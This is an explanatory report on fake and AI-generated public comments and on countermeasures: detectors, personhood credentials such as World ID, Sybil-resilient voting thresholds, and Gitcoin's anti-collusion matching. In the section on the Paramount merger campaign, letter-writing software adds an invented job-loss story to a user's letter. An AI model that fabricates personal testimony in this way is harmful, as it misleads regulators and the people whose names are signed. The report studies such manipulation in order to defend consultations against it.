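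The number of emails had made the district's staff suspicious. Its cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent a message or authorised someone to send it for them. Only five replied, of whom two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the message.

Five replies are too few to estimate reliably how many senders of the 20,000 emails would deny writing. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent, or 3,000 to 19,000 senders. With 100 replies and 60 denials, the interval would have narrowed to between 50 and 70 percent. The five were also volunteers, so the uncertainty is greater than this interval shows.

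CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten, since people would not necessarily remember such a message nearly a year later. In the 2017 survey, only 4 percent of the supposed supporters of net neutrality who replied denied their comments, although they were answering several months later, which gives a rough idea of how often people forget. If genuine senders forget at that rate, the chance that at least three out of five would forget is less than one in a thousand. If a fifth of them forget, the chance is about 6 percent. Forgetfulness is therefore an unlikely explanation for all three denials, unless people forget this kind of email much more easily or those who had forgotten were much more likely to reply. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

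The role of AI is also in dispute. Clevinger did not respond to the Los Angeles Times before it published its story, but he said afterwards that CiviClick had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, though other clients were now using that tool. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had produced the emails or chosen whom to contact. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the campaign approached more than half a million people from CiviClick's database. If that is right, about one in 25 of them sent a message.

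Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said that the district had explained the cost of the rules badly and that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. He did not answer questions about who had paid. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. This connection does not show who funded the emails.

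It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* quotes Klink, who had an interest in agreeing, as saying that they made a big difference because the district was not used to receiving so many. But Klink also listed other opponents, including almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, objected to the higher cost of appliances, a reason she could have had without reading any of the emails. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been enough.

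The district's spokeswoman said no clear rule allows it to exclude AI-generated comments, ZDNet Korea reports. In the Los Angeles Times, Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, called for the state's attorney general and two district attorneys to investigate, but none of them appears to have announced an investigation. Nichols also supports Senate Bill 1159, which would tighten the law on using people's names in such campaigns. She treats the South Coast emails as fake because a majority of the people who replied denied sending them, but that majority was three people.

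Her evidence from other campaigns is stronger. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group sent dozens of comments on air-quality rules through a similar platform, Speak4, and ten residents said they had not sent the messages in their names. Ten denials out of dozens are much harder to dismiss than three out of 20,000. In Ohio, officials have received apparently fake comments against renewable energy, and regulators have done little about them, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

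### When every message is different

Kao found the 1.3 million template comments because they all made the same argument in almost the same words. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that comments written by a language model would be harder to identify as coordinated. A model can vary the argument as well as the wording.

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 comments to the federal website on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He had generated them with GPT-2, an early language model that writes far worse than current ones. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and people he asked to tell them apart from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

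The CDO Council, a body of federal data officers, describes a US government pilot in which software compared the meanings of comments and so caught synonyms and paraphrases that literal matching misses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and to flag near-duplicates generated by a single organisation.

This helps officials read thousands of comments, but it cannot separate fakes from genuine agreement. Two parents who worry that a chatbot will give their children medical advice will write comments with similar meanings. A loose similarity threshold would flag their comments as coordinated, while a strict one would miss comments that a language model had varied.

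When invented comments are rare, many of the comments flagged by even an accurate detector can come from real people. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of invented comments and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine ones. If 2,000 out of 20,000 comments are invented, it flags 1,800 of them and 360 genuine ones, so about one flagged comment in six is genuine. If only 200 are invented, it flags 180 of them and 396 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged comments are genuine.

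Another method is to check whether a machine wrote the text. For the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC consultations through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The post rightly cautions that detectors make mistakes, and that most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, in consultations that no mass campaign had targeted. It also discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its text from the researchers' prompts and data.

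The other comments contained some AI-written text, which is hard to interpret. A filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT appeared human in its opening sections, on the company's own circumstances, and partly AI-written in later ones on standard technical rules. The company's lawyers may have used a chatbot to draft parts of those later sections. A person who struggles with written English may use one to write an entire comment that sincerely expresses their views. The industry's fake comments of 2017, meanwhile, contained no text from a language model. AI detectors are therefore a poor test of whether a comment expresses a real person's view.

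Organisers who can't identify fake comments from the text can still check technical traces and contact the supposed authors. A language model can vary the wording of 20,000 comments, but it does not supply 20,000 working mailboxes or home internet connections. An attacker can buy or steal those, but will often get many of them from the same source, as LCX Digital did. Organisers can look for signs of a shared source only if they have recorded how each comment arrived. The FCC had server logs but refused to release them to BuzzFeed News, whose investigation relied on records of bulk uploads instead.

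### Real people, invented reasons

Asking people about comments submitted in their names works less well if they did press "send". In August 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was suing to block the film and television company Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities was campaigning for the merger and urging Californians to write to him. Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, tested the group's website that month and described the test in The Contrarian.

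The website asked her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. She typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The software returned a draft letter, signed with her name, that urged Bonta to drop his opposition. The letter also recalled a time when she had been unable to find steady work, which she had not mentioned.

Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company that supplies the software, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. He says the campaign is independent of Paramount but would not say who pays for it. The website lets people review a letter before they send it, and Antell didn't send hers. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026), which is also hostile to the merger, repeats her findings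 but adds no tests. It is unknown how many people sent a letter without reading it closely.

A supporter who skims such a draft and sends it would pass every check in the earlier cases, because the person exists, the email address works, and they would confirm that they sent it. The organisers would have to ask whether the story is true and whether the person agrees with the conclusion. These questions matter more in a consultation like OpenAI's, where the developer uses people's explanations as well as their choices. A hundred invented stories about job loss could persuade a developer that the problem is common, even if every sender is real and sincerely supports the policy.

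### Form letters from real supporters

Detection software flags form letters from genuine campaigns for several of the same reasons it flags fake comments. A campaign produces thousands of identical texts, which often arrive in a burst when the organisation uploads them. These patterns are evidence that somebody coordinated the letters, but they don't establish fraud. The letter from battleforthenet.com, for example, appeared 2.8 million times in the 2017 docket. If the FCC had deleted all duplicates, it would have discarded comments from people who had signed that letter because they agreed with it.

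Advocacy groups have objected to this kind of filtering. While ACUS was drafting its recommendations in 2021, a coalition wrote that agencies must not treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones, in a statement published by Free Press, which campaigns for net neutrality. The coalition argued that mass comments are an especially important way for communities of colour to participate. Large companies can pay lawyers to write original comments, but for many other people a form letter is the only practical way to take part.

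ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) also distinguishes between near-identical comments that organisations arrange in large numbers, fraudulent comments, and computer-generated comments. ACUS summarises the final recommendation as advising agencies to use software to combine duplicates and to encourage groups to submit one comment with many signatures.

A regulator loses little by combining duplicates if it really considers only the arguments, because 2.8 million copies contain the same argument as one. But in a consultation that measures support, the number of signatures is part of the result, so the organisers would have to keep the signatures and find out how many in each campaign are genuine. They could ask a random sample of the people on each campaign's list whether they signed the letter, understood it and agree with it. Real supporters are unlikely to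 deny signing, so a campaign that has them would lose very few signatures.

The organisers would have to contact these people themselves instead of accepting a campaign's own records. The Attorney General found that in at least three other campaigns, LCX Digital had fabricated all or nearly all of the records of consent it had for its clients.

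## Personhood credentials and World ID: proving that each participant is one person

An agency that emails every commenter a confirmation link learns that somebody controls each mailbox, but not whether one person controls fifty of them. It could ask for names and documents instead, but that would take away participants' anonymity and deter many of them. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a digital credential that would let a website count each person once without learning who anyone is. The 32 co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, and they list public input on the design of AI systems among the possible uses.

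Under the proposal, an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The holder keeps the credential on a phone and uses it on any website that asks for one.

In such a system, each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and must make holders renew it or prove from time to time that it is still theirs, which limits theft and sale. Holders must also have a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody must be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

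Adler and colleagues rely on the fact that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Even a language model that answers surveys convincingly cannot present a passport in person.

Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, but can hold credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on a single institution. If a consultation accepts credentials from three issuers, one person could vote three times. Organisers can reduce repeat voting by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether somebody has already used it to get a credential.

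### One enrolment and one vote

Suppose Ana wants to vote in a consultation about a chatbot's rules, and an issuer accepts passports as proof of uniqueness. The issuer checks that her passport is authentic and that nobody has enrolled with it before. Her phone then generates a private key (a long secret number) and a matching public key. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The issuer adds her public key to its list of valid keys and marks the passport as used. It doesn't need to record which key belongs to which passport.

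When Ana opens the consultation's website, her phone calculates a number called a nullifier:

N = H(k, c)

Here k is her private key, c is the name of the consultation, and H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. The phone sends N to the website with a proof that the sender knows a private key matching some public key on the issuer's list, and calculated N from that key and the name of this consultation.

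The phone has to prove this without revealing the key, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof. In a simple example, Ana has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

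The website checks the proof, finds no earlier vote under N, and accepts Ana's vote. If she tries to vote again with the same credential, her phone produces the same N and the website rejects the vote. A different website has a different c, and therefore a different N, so the two sites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. Even an issuer that secretly recorded which public key was Ana's could not find her vote, because calculating N requires the private key, which stays on her phone.

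The credential cannot protect Ana from other kinds of tracking. Adler and colleagues warn that websites can still recognise people by their browsers. She would also reveal her identity if she mentioned her job and village in a written comment.

The organisers decide how much history to keep by choosing the name c. If they use the same name for every round, each person keeps one pseudonym, so people can change their votes and the organisers can look for accounts that always vote together. If they use a new name for each round, participants get more privacy, but the organisers can't look for accounts that vote together across rounds.

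### Four ways to recognise a second application

The cryptography ensures that each key on the list gets one vote. It cannot show whether Ana has already enrolled under another key, so the issuer needs another way to check.

Government documents are the simplest basis for a credential, because a state has already done much of the identity checking. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which an issuer can check remotely. Many American identity cards can be checked remotely only by photograph or video, and AI can fake both. One person can also be counted twice, because a dual citizen may have two passports and a renewed passport often has a new number. About 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite.

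Nearly everyone has fingerprints or irises, so biometrics can include people without identity documents. The issuer measures a part of the body and compares it with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. This requires trust in the scanning device, and the error rate may vary between demographic groups. A person whose iris data is stolen cannot replace it.

An issuer can also let existing members vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weak evidence that they haven't enrolled before, since a woman could get one credential through her colleagues and another through her church. Douceur's problem of colluding members applies here too. People with few social ties may have nobody to vouch for them.

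Simultaneous in-person events, sometimes called pseudonym parties, require no documents or scans. Everyone gathers at the same hour, in one hall or several, and each person receives one token before the doors reopen. Nobody can be in two halls at once, so this meets Douceur's condition that tests must happen at the same time. Adler and colleagues mention such events only as a way to start a network of people who vouch for each other. The events would exclude the same people as other in-person meetings, and a dishonest organiser could keep spare tokens. A worldwide consultation would also have to hold some events in the middle of the night.

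### World ID and its iris scans

World ID is by far the largest of these schemes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. The project launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and offered people cryptocurrency for an iris scan. It later shortened its name to World.

People enrol by looking into the Orb, a device about the size of a beach ball. It turns the pattern of the iris into a code of 12,800 digits, according to INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University. The system then compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled. Two scans of the same eye are never quite identical, because the light, the angle and the eyelids change, so iris recognition software treats two codes as a match if the number of differing digits is below a set limit. If the limit is too high, the software rejects newcomers whose eyes merely resemble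 somebody else's, and if it is too low, some people can enrol twice.

As the database grows, the check wrongly rejects a larger share of newcomers. Suppose two different people's codes match by accident once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would compare each newcomer with all of them and wrongly reject about 1.8 percent of newcomers. With a billion people enrolled, which is World's goal, it would wrongly reject 63 percent at the same error rate.

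Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that the company says it does not store names, images or biometric templates. But a duplicate check needs something derived from each earlier iris scan to compare new scans with. Encrypting that information or dividing it between several organisations makes abuse harder, though users still have to trust that this is done properly.

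World counted 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, 12.35 million people verified by iris in April 2025 and 17.9 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. About 1.1 million of the 17.9 million were in North America, so a U.S. consultation that required an iris-verified World ID would exclude more than 99 percent of Americans.

Other totals are much larger because they include ID holders who have never visited an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* notes that World claimed 26.1 million ID holders in April 2025, more than half of whom had never visited one. World has also added passport-based credentials, as Biometric Update reported in October 2024, and selfie checks. Organisers who accept a World ID have to specify which kind, because a consultation that accepted unverified IDs would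 have almost no protection against duplicates.

### Regulators' orders and a change of business

Fortune (2025) reported bans on World ID in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. Brazil, Portugal, Kenya, South Korea and Indonesia have also acted against the project or objected to it, though governments have since lifted some restrictions. Many of the disputes concern whether people who need money can freely consent to being scanned for payment.

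Kenya's data protection authority found that Tools for Humanity had paid people in cryptocurrency for their data, which broke the rule that they must hand it over voluntarily. It also found that the company had not assessed the privacy risks before it began scanning. The company has since deleted the Kenyan data, and the authority has confirmed the deletion.

In São Paulo, prosecutors allege that World's operators paid more than 400,000 people the equivalent of $59 to $138 each to be scanned, mostly in busy, low-income areas. Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID's biometric data collection practices* reports that the prosecutors want at least R$240 million in collective compensation, about R$600 per person. Brazil's data protection authority had already ordered World to suspend its payments, but a city council inquiry found that the app kept offering rewards. Tools for Humanity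 had not commented on the lawsuit when the article appeared.

In November 2025, Thai authorities ordered the project's local representative to stop scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people. Deletion protects those people, but once their codes are gone, the duplicate check cannot detect that they have enrolled before. The issuer would also have to cancel their old credentials to prevent duplicates.

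In 2026 World shifted from paying individuals to selling to companies. It announced partnerships with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and others in April. In June, after layoffs, Tools for Humanity said it would charge apps for verification and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. The World Foundation raised $52.5 million in July, PYMNTS reported in *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). By October World was offering tools for banks and AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

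Matt Moynahan, who runs GetReal Security, argues that a system built to give consumers cryptocurrency is a poor foundation for company security. World replies that the latest version of World ID lets organisations replace compromised keys, recover lost accounts and check that the same verified person is present throughout a session, Biometric Update reports in *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. The session check would help in long deliberations, where somebody might enrol in person and then let a chatbot answer for them, but a one-minute vote leaves little time for it.

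### Exclusion, coercion, issuer power and resale

A consultation that requires a credential excludes everyone who cannot or will not get one. Refugees may have no identity papers, and some older people may find the technology too difficult. Adler and colleagues argue that several issuers, each using a different method, would reach more people than one. They also suggest making credentials optional where possible, but acknowledge that others may then discount what people without them say. If a consultation counts votes, an optional credential protects against fake participants only if the organisers count people with and without credentials separately.

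People can be coerced when they enrol, as the Brazilian and Kenyan authorities feared, or when they vote. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. An employer could stand over workers while they vote, and the cryptography would not prevent this.

Publishing votes so that others can check the results could make bribery easier. If organisers published each vote beside its nullifier, Ana could prove how she had voted by showing a buyer that her phone produced that number. Organisers could prevent this by replacing the nullifiers with random numbers before publication, but outsiders could then no longer check that each vote came from a different credential.

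A dishonest issuer could add 10,000 invented public keys to its list and use them to vote. Websites would accept these votes because the proof shows only that a key is on the list. The privacy that protects Ana would also hide the invented voters. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, published software and a choice of issuers. An auditor could, for example, compare the number of keys with the number of passports used, but would find it harder to check that 10,000 iris codes came from living eyes.

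Altman's two roles make this a practical concern for AI consultations. If OpenAI accepted only World IDs in a consultation about its models, people with close ties to the developer would decide who could take part. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so. The 2024 proposal has three co-authors from OpenAI and acknowledges help from an employee of Tools for Humanity, but it says it does not endorse World ID.

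People can also sell or lend credentials, and participants in the blockchain projects Gitcoin and Idena have already rented out verified identities. Adler and colleagues reply that strictly limiting each person to one credential reduces the supply and makes people reluctant to part with theirs. They also recommend short expiry dates. These defences work better against permanent sale than against lending for a single vote. If Ana had not planned to take part in a consultation, she could vote in it as a buyer wished and lose very little, because she could still use her credential everywhere else.

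### Proving membership of a group

Requiring a credential would have limited some of the earlier attacks. The student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have been counted once, or a few times if there were several issuers. In a consultation like Anthropic's, nine hostile accounts would have required at least three people if each person could hold three credentials.

A personhood credential would not stop people from posing as members of a group to fill its quota places, astroturfing or feigning diversity, because real people with one vote each can do all three. World's AgentKit, introduced in March 2026, lets AI agents act for verified people, so a valid proof of personhood does not show that a person thought about the question.

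Issuers could certify other facts just as privately. Adler and colleagues note that people could combine a personhood credential with one that shows where they live, and that anonymous credentials can prove someone's age without revealing anything else. States already record ages and addresses, but for most groups a consultation might want to protect, someone would first have to decide who belongs and then keep a list.

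A zero-knowledge proof can hide which member of a group cast a vote, but whoever certified the members may still have a list of all their names. Such a list is dangerous if membership carries a stigma, because someone could steal it or a court could demand it. Members would also be carrying evidence of their membership on their phones.

Small groups also offer less anonymity. Suppose an issuer certifies 400 members of a religious minority, and the organisers ask each participant to choose one of ten regions and one of five age bands. There are 50 combinations, so on average only eight members share each one. If the organisers also ask about gender, the average falls to about four, and a neighbour might be able to tell from a written comment which of them wrote it.

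The organisers could let people declare their own membership without proof, which is safer for real members but lets some impostors in. They would then need a vote-counting method that still works when some votes are fake.

### How large a majority has to be

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that no detection method will remove every fake. They ask how much support a proposal needs before its supporters can be sure that most genuine voters want it.

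Let n be the number of votes and s the share that is fake, so there are sn fake votes and (1 − s)n genuine ones. In the worst case every fake supports the proposal. If more than (1/2 + s/2)n votes are in favour, then even after subtracting all the fakes, the number of genuine votes in favour is more than

(1/2 + s/2)n − sn = (1 − s)n/2

which is half of the genuine votes. A lower threshold would not be safe, because all the fakes and slightly less than half of the genuine voters could reach it together.

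With 1,000 votes of which 2 percent are fake, a proposal needs more than 51 percent, or at least 511 votes. At most 20 of those are fake, so at least 491 of the 980 genuine voters, a majority, support it. Adding 20 imaginary votes against the proposal and requiring a simple majority of all 1,020 would give the same result. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule this way, as virtual votes for leaving things as they are.

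The protection has a drawback, because fakes can also vote against a proposal that genuine voters want. The table shows how much genuine support a proposal needs to pass when they do.

| Share of votes that is fake | Approval must exceed | Genuine support must exceed, if every fake votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 52% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 40% | 70% | Impossible |

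Once a third of the votes are fake, the fakes can block any change even if every genuine voter supports it, but they still cannot force a change through. Shahaf and colleagues call protection against forced changes safety, and the ability of genuine voters to make changes liveness. With 40 percent fakes, the 70 percent threshold is safe, but genuine voters cannot change anything unless some of the fakes vote with them.

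The rule therefore depends on having an acceptable status quo. Without one, the only voting rules that give nobody a reason to create fakes are those that choose a unanimous favourite if there is one and otherwise pick a winner at random, according to work by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that Shahaf and colleagues cite. For a chatbot, the status quo is usually the developer's existing rules. A high threshold makes those rules harder to replace, so a developer that likes its own rules has a reason to overestimate the number of fakes.

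Fakes also gain influence when real people don't vote. Meir and colleagues give an example with three honest voters and two fakes. If two of the honest voters don't vote, the fakes have two of the three votes cast and can win although all three honest people disagree. Suppose that 800 of a group's 1,000 members vote, along with 20 fakes. A proposal that gets more than 51.2 percent of the votes must have the support of a majority of the 800. To guarantee a majority of all 1,000, even if every absent member is opposed, it would need more than 520 of the 820 votes, or 63.4 percent. If only half the members voted, no result could guarantee that majority. Inviting people at random helps, because the absent members' views can then be estimated from those who vote, provided that the people who refuse are not too different.

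### Setting a threshold for each group

The overall share of fake votes can badly mislead organisers who count by group. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 votes are fake, and eight of the fakes are in a group with 20 places. The share of fakes is 2 percent overall but 40 percent in that group. If the organisers apply the overall threshold of 51 percent to the group, a proposal needs 11 votes there. With the eight fake votes, it could pass with the support of only three of the group's 12 real members.

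The correct threshold for this group is 70 percent. A proposal now needs 15 of the 20 votes, so at least seven real members must support it. But if the eight fakes vote no, the proposal fails even if all 12 real members vote yes. If the consultation requires every group's approval, these eight fakes can block any proposal, even though they are less than 1 percent of all participants.

For this calculation, anyone outside the group counts as fake, even a real person with a valid personhood credential. So organisers can't work out the right threshold for a group just from knowing that their credentials have removed nearly all duplicate accounts.

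Opinion groups are harder to protect because fake participants can choose which group they join by how they vote. If a consultation may contain 20 fakes, the organisers have to allow for all 20 joining the same group. In a group of 200 accounts, they would make up 10 percent, so the threshold would need to be 55 percent. In a group of 60 or fewer, they would make up at least a third and could block every proposal. For this method to keep a group both safe and able to approve proposals, the group needs more than three times as many accounts as there are fakes in the whole consultation.

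Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of fakes by checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If organisers check 100 voters and find two fakes, the true share could plausibly be as high as 7 percent, so a cautious threshold would be 53.5 percent. They suggest checking voters' Facebook profiles, which was more useful in 2019 than it is now that software can invent a convincing profile.

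In a group of 20, the organisers can speak to everyone, which is cheaper than building a credential system. If they confirm 15 members and cannot reach the other five, up to a quarter of the group may be fake, and 13 votes guarantee a majority of the genuine members. The group can still reach a decision if six people do not answer, but not if seven do not. The possible share of fakes is then 35 percent, and the organisers have to keep calling, find replacements or stop giving the group a veto.

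## Gitcoin and Idena: splitting, renting and disguising real people

A valid credential shows that a participant is one person, but not that the person acts alone or on their own behalf. Two blockchain projects show how much this matters when money depends on the number of separate people taking part. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform that tops up donations, many of them to open-source software projects, by an amount that grows with the number of donors. Idena is a network that paid regular rewards to every account with a distinct person behind it. Neither consults anyone about AI, but Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), who designed Gitcoin's current formula, present it in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* as a framework for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment.

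### One gift of $100 or a hundred gifts of $1

Gitcoin's original method, quadratic funding, comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If n donors give a project the amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and sponsors pay the difference between F and what the donors gave, which is called the match. One gift of $100 produces (√100)² = $100, so there is no match. The same $100 sent as 100 gifts of $1 produces (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which sponsors pay $9,900. The idea is that 100 small donors are better evidence of a widely shared benefit than one large donor.

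The formula gives a project the same total whether the contributions come from 100 people or from one person with 100 accounts. Dividing a fixed sum equally among n accounts multiplies the project's total by n.

In practice nobody collects $9,900 this way, because the sponsors' money is limited. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, explain that a Gitcoin round usually has a pool of $50,000 to $200,000 and a fixed list of vetted projects. Gitcoin scales all the matches to fit the pool, and most rounds also cap each project's share. If the matches in a round came to $1 million and the pool held $50,000, each project would get 5 percent of its match, so the $9,900 would shrink to $495. That is still almost five times what the donor spent, and it comes out of the other projects' matches.

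Quadratic voting, a related method, counts the square root of what each person spends on an issue, so an attacker can also gain votes there by splitting money over many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed votes from five organisations that govern blockchain projects. On Uniswap, an attacker could have matched the honest voters' power this way for an average of $74,900. If each token had counted as one vote, matching them would have cost some $300 million, about 4,000 times as much. The calculation assumes that no additional honest voters would have turned out to stop the attack.

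Real donors can get a similar gain by agreement. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two project owners who have the same amount to spend. If each gives $100 to their own project, neither gets a match. If each gives $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's, both projects receive (√50 + √50)² = $200. An owner who keeps the agreement when the other doesn't ends up with $50 after spending $100, so the owners have to trust each other or expect to meet again in the next round.

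Larger rings can tolerate some cheating. By the same formula, ten owners who each spread $100 evenly over all ten projects get $1,000 each. If only four of them keep their word, those four still get back more than they put in. A limited pool reduces these gains, but all ten owners would still pass an identity check.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl expected this. They recommended verifying identities, auditing small groups that receive large sums, and setting penalties much larger than the fraud, since many frauds go undetected. But they thought collusion might be the method's greatest challenge, because deterring it conflicts with building a community. For example, friends may all support a project that one of them runs simply because they like the project.

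### How many of Gitcoin's donors were fake

Gitcoin could not see who owned an account, so it paid reviewers to look at samples of accounts and judge which were fake. It then flagged suspicious accounts among the rest, using software trained on those judgements and some fixed rules. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives these figures for four successive rounds, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

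| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 853 |
| 12 | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 8,100 |
| 13 | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 2,071 |
| 14 | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 16,073 |

The intervals account for sampling error, but not for possible mistakes by reviewers or a possibly flawed definition of a fake. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Lessa Bernardineli, 2021) also gives an estimate of 26.3 percent for that round, which includes accounts that Gitcoin had "squelched", or barred from affecting the match.

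Gitcoin's response changed as the numbers grew. In round 9, the software flagged more accounts than the reviewers could check, so Gitcoin chose not to punish anyone. It covered the cost itself, which it called paying the "fraud tax", and no project received less than it expected. For round 11, Lessa Bernardineli put this tax at only 0.61 percent of the funding. By round 14, Gitcoin was squelching accounts on a large scale, which it estimated had saved $879,000.

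Some of that money was probably meant for projects with real supporters. Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 donors in round 14 but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. Even if it caught every fake, it also flagged about 6,200 real people, more than one in six honest donors. The brief attributes this partly to a cut in the number of human reviews, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000.

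Many of the fake accounts belonged to people hoping to collect the free tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give to their early supporters. These people donated small sums from many accounts. According to the brief, this has the same effect on the matching pool as using fake accounts to direct money to a particular project.

Gitcoin also scored donors' identities. Under its Trust Bonus, a donor who had verified nothing counted for 50 percent in the match, and one who had linked enough accounts, such as Google, GitHub or the identity service BrightID, for up to 150 percent. Gitcoin Passport later collected such evidence as digital "stamps". Strict verification can exclude many real people, which the brief illustrates with 100 imaginary applicants, 20 of them fake. It might fully admit only 20 people and give another 20 partial credit. If everyone could take part and software removed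 15 suspects, two of them wrongly, 78 real people and seven fakes would remain.

By round 20, Gitcoin planned to replace the stamps with a model that scored each donor's blockchain account from 0 to 100 by comparing its history with those of known humans and known fakes. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, presents this as easier for donors, many of whom had found the stamps too much work. But when a reader asked about a community new to Ethereum, whose members would have no history to score, the reply conceded that this was a gap. Joel_m and umarkhaneth also warn that the model may have looked good partly because nobody had had a chance to game it yet.

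### Discounting supporters who belong together

The match can also be written as the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over all pairs of donors i and j. A hundred donors of $1 make 4,950 pairs, each worth $2, which gives the $9,900 again. This suggests limiting collusion by paying less for pairs of donors who are closely connected, which doesn't require finding out who is fake.

In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) summarise their longer paper, "Beyond Collusion Resistance". They argue that planned fraud is mathematically no different from ordinary coordination among people who know each other. The proof that quadratic funding is efficient assumes selfish donors who act alone, so it fails for friends as well as for fake accounts. They found that two earlier discounts did not meet their definition of collusion resistance, and that under a third, a donation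 could fail to increase the project's funding at all.

The designers replaced it with connection-oriented cluster matching, which came with mathematical guarantees. If all members of a group increased their gifts to a project, the match would grow only with the square root of the increase. The formula compared groups in pairs and took an extra square root of a donor's gift when the donor had ties to the other group. Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that this reduced almost every gift in the calculation, and all the projects ended up with similar amounts. People at Gitcoin complained that good projects no longer stood out, so the designers switched to a simpler version and gave up the guarantees.

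For every pair of groups, the simpler version ignores donors who belong to both, adds up the gifts from each side, multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and doubles it. If a donor belongs to several groups, each group gets credit for only part of the gift. In the table, 100 donors give $1 each to a project, and each belongs to either community A or community B, but not both. The amounts are before scaling to the pool.

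| Donors | Match under quadratic funding | Match under cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from A | $9,900 | $0 |
| 90 from A, 10 from B | $9,900 | $60 |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | $9,900 | $100 |

As with Community Notes, support counts for more when it comes from both sides. If someone in group A splits a gift among 100 accounts that are all in group A, the match doesn't change.

But donors now have a reason to hide what they have in common. Suppose 20 of A's donors in the last row are also members of B. The formula excludes them, leaving 30 donors on one side and 50 on the other, and the match falls to about $77. If the 20 hide their membership in B, the match returns to $100.

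They could get an even larger match by appearing to have no ties at all. When 100 donors of $1 form k separate groups of equal size, the match is $100 × (k − 1). Ten groups of ten get $900, and 100 groups of one get the full $9,900. The formula now rewards splitting into more groups instead of more people, so its protection depends on how hard it is to fake a separate group.

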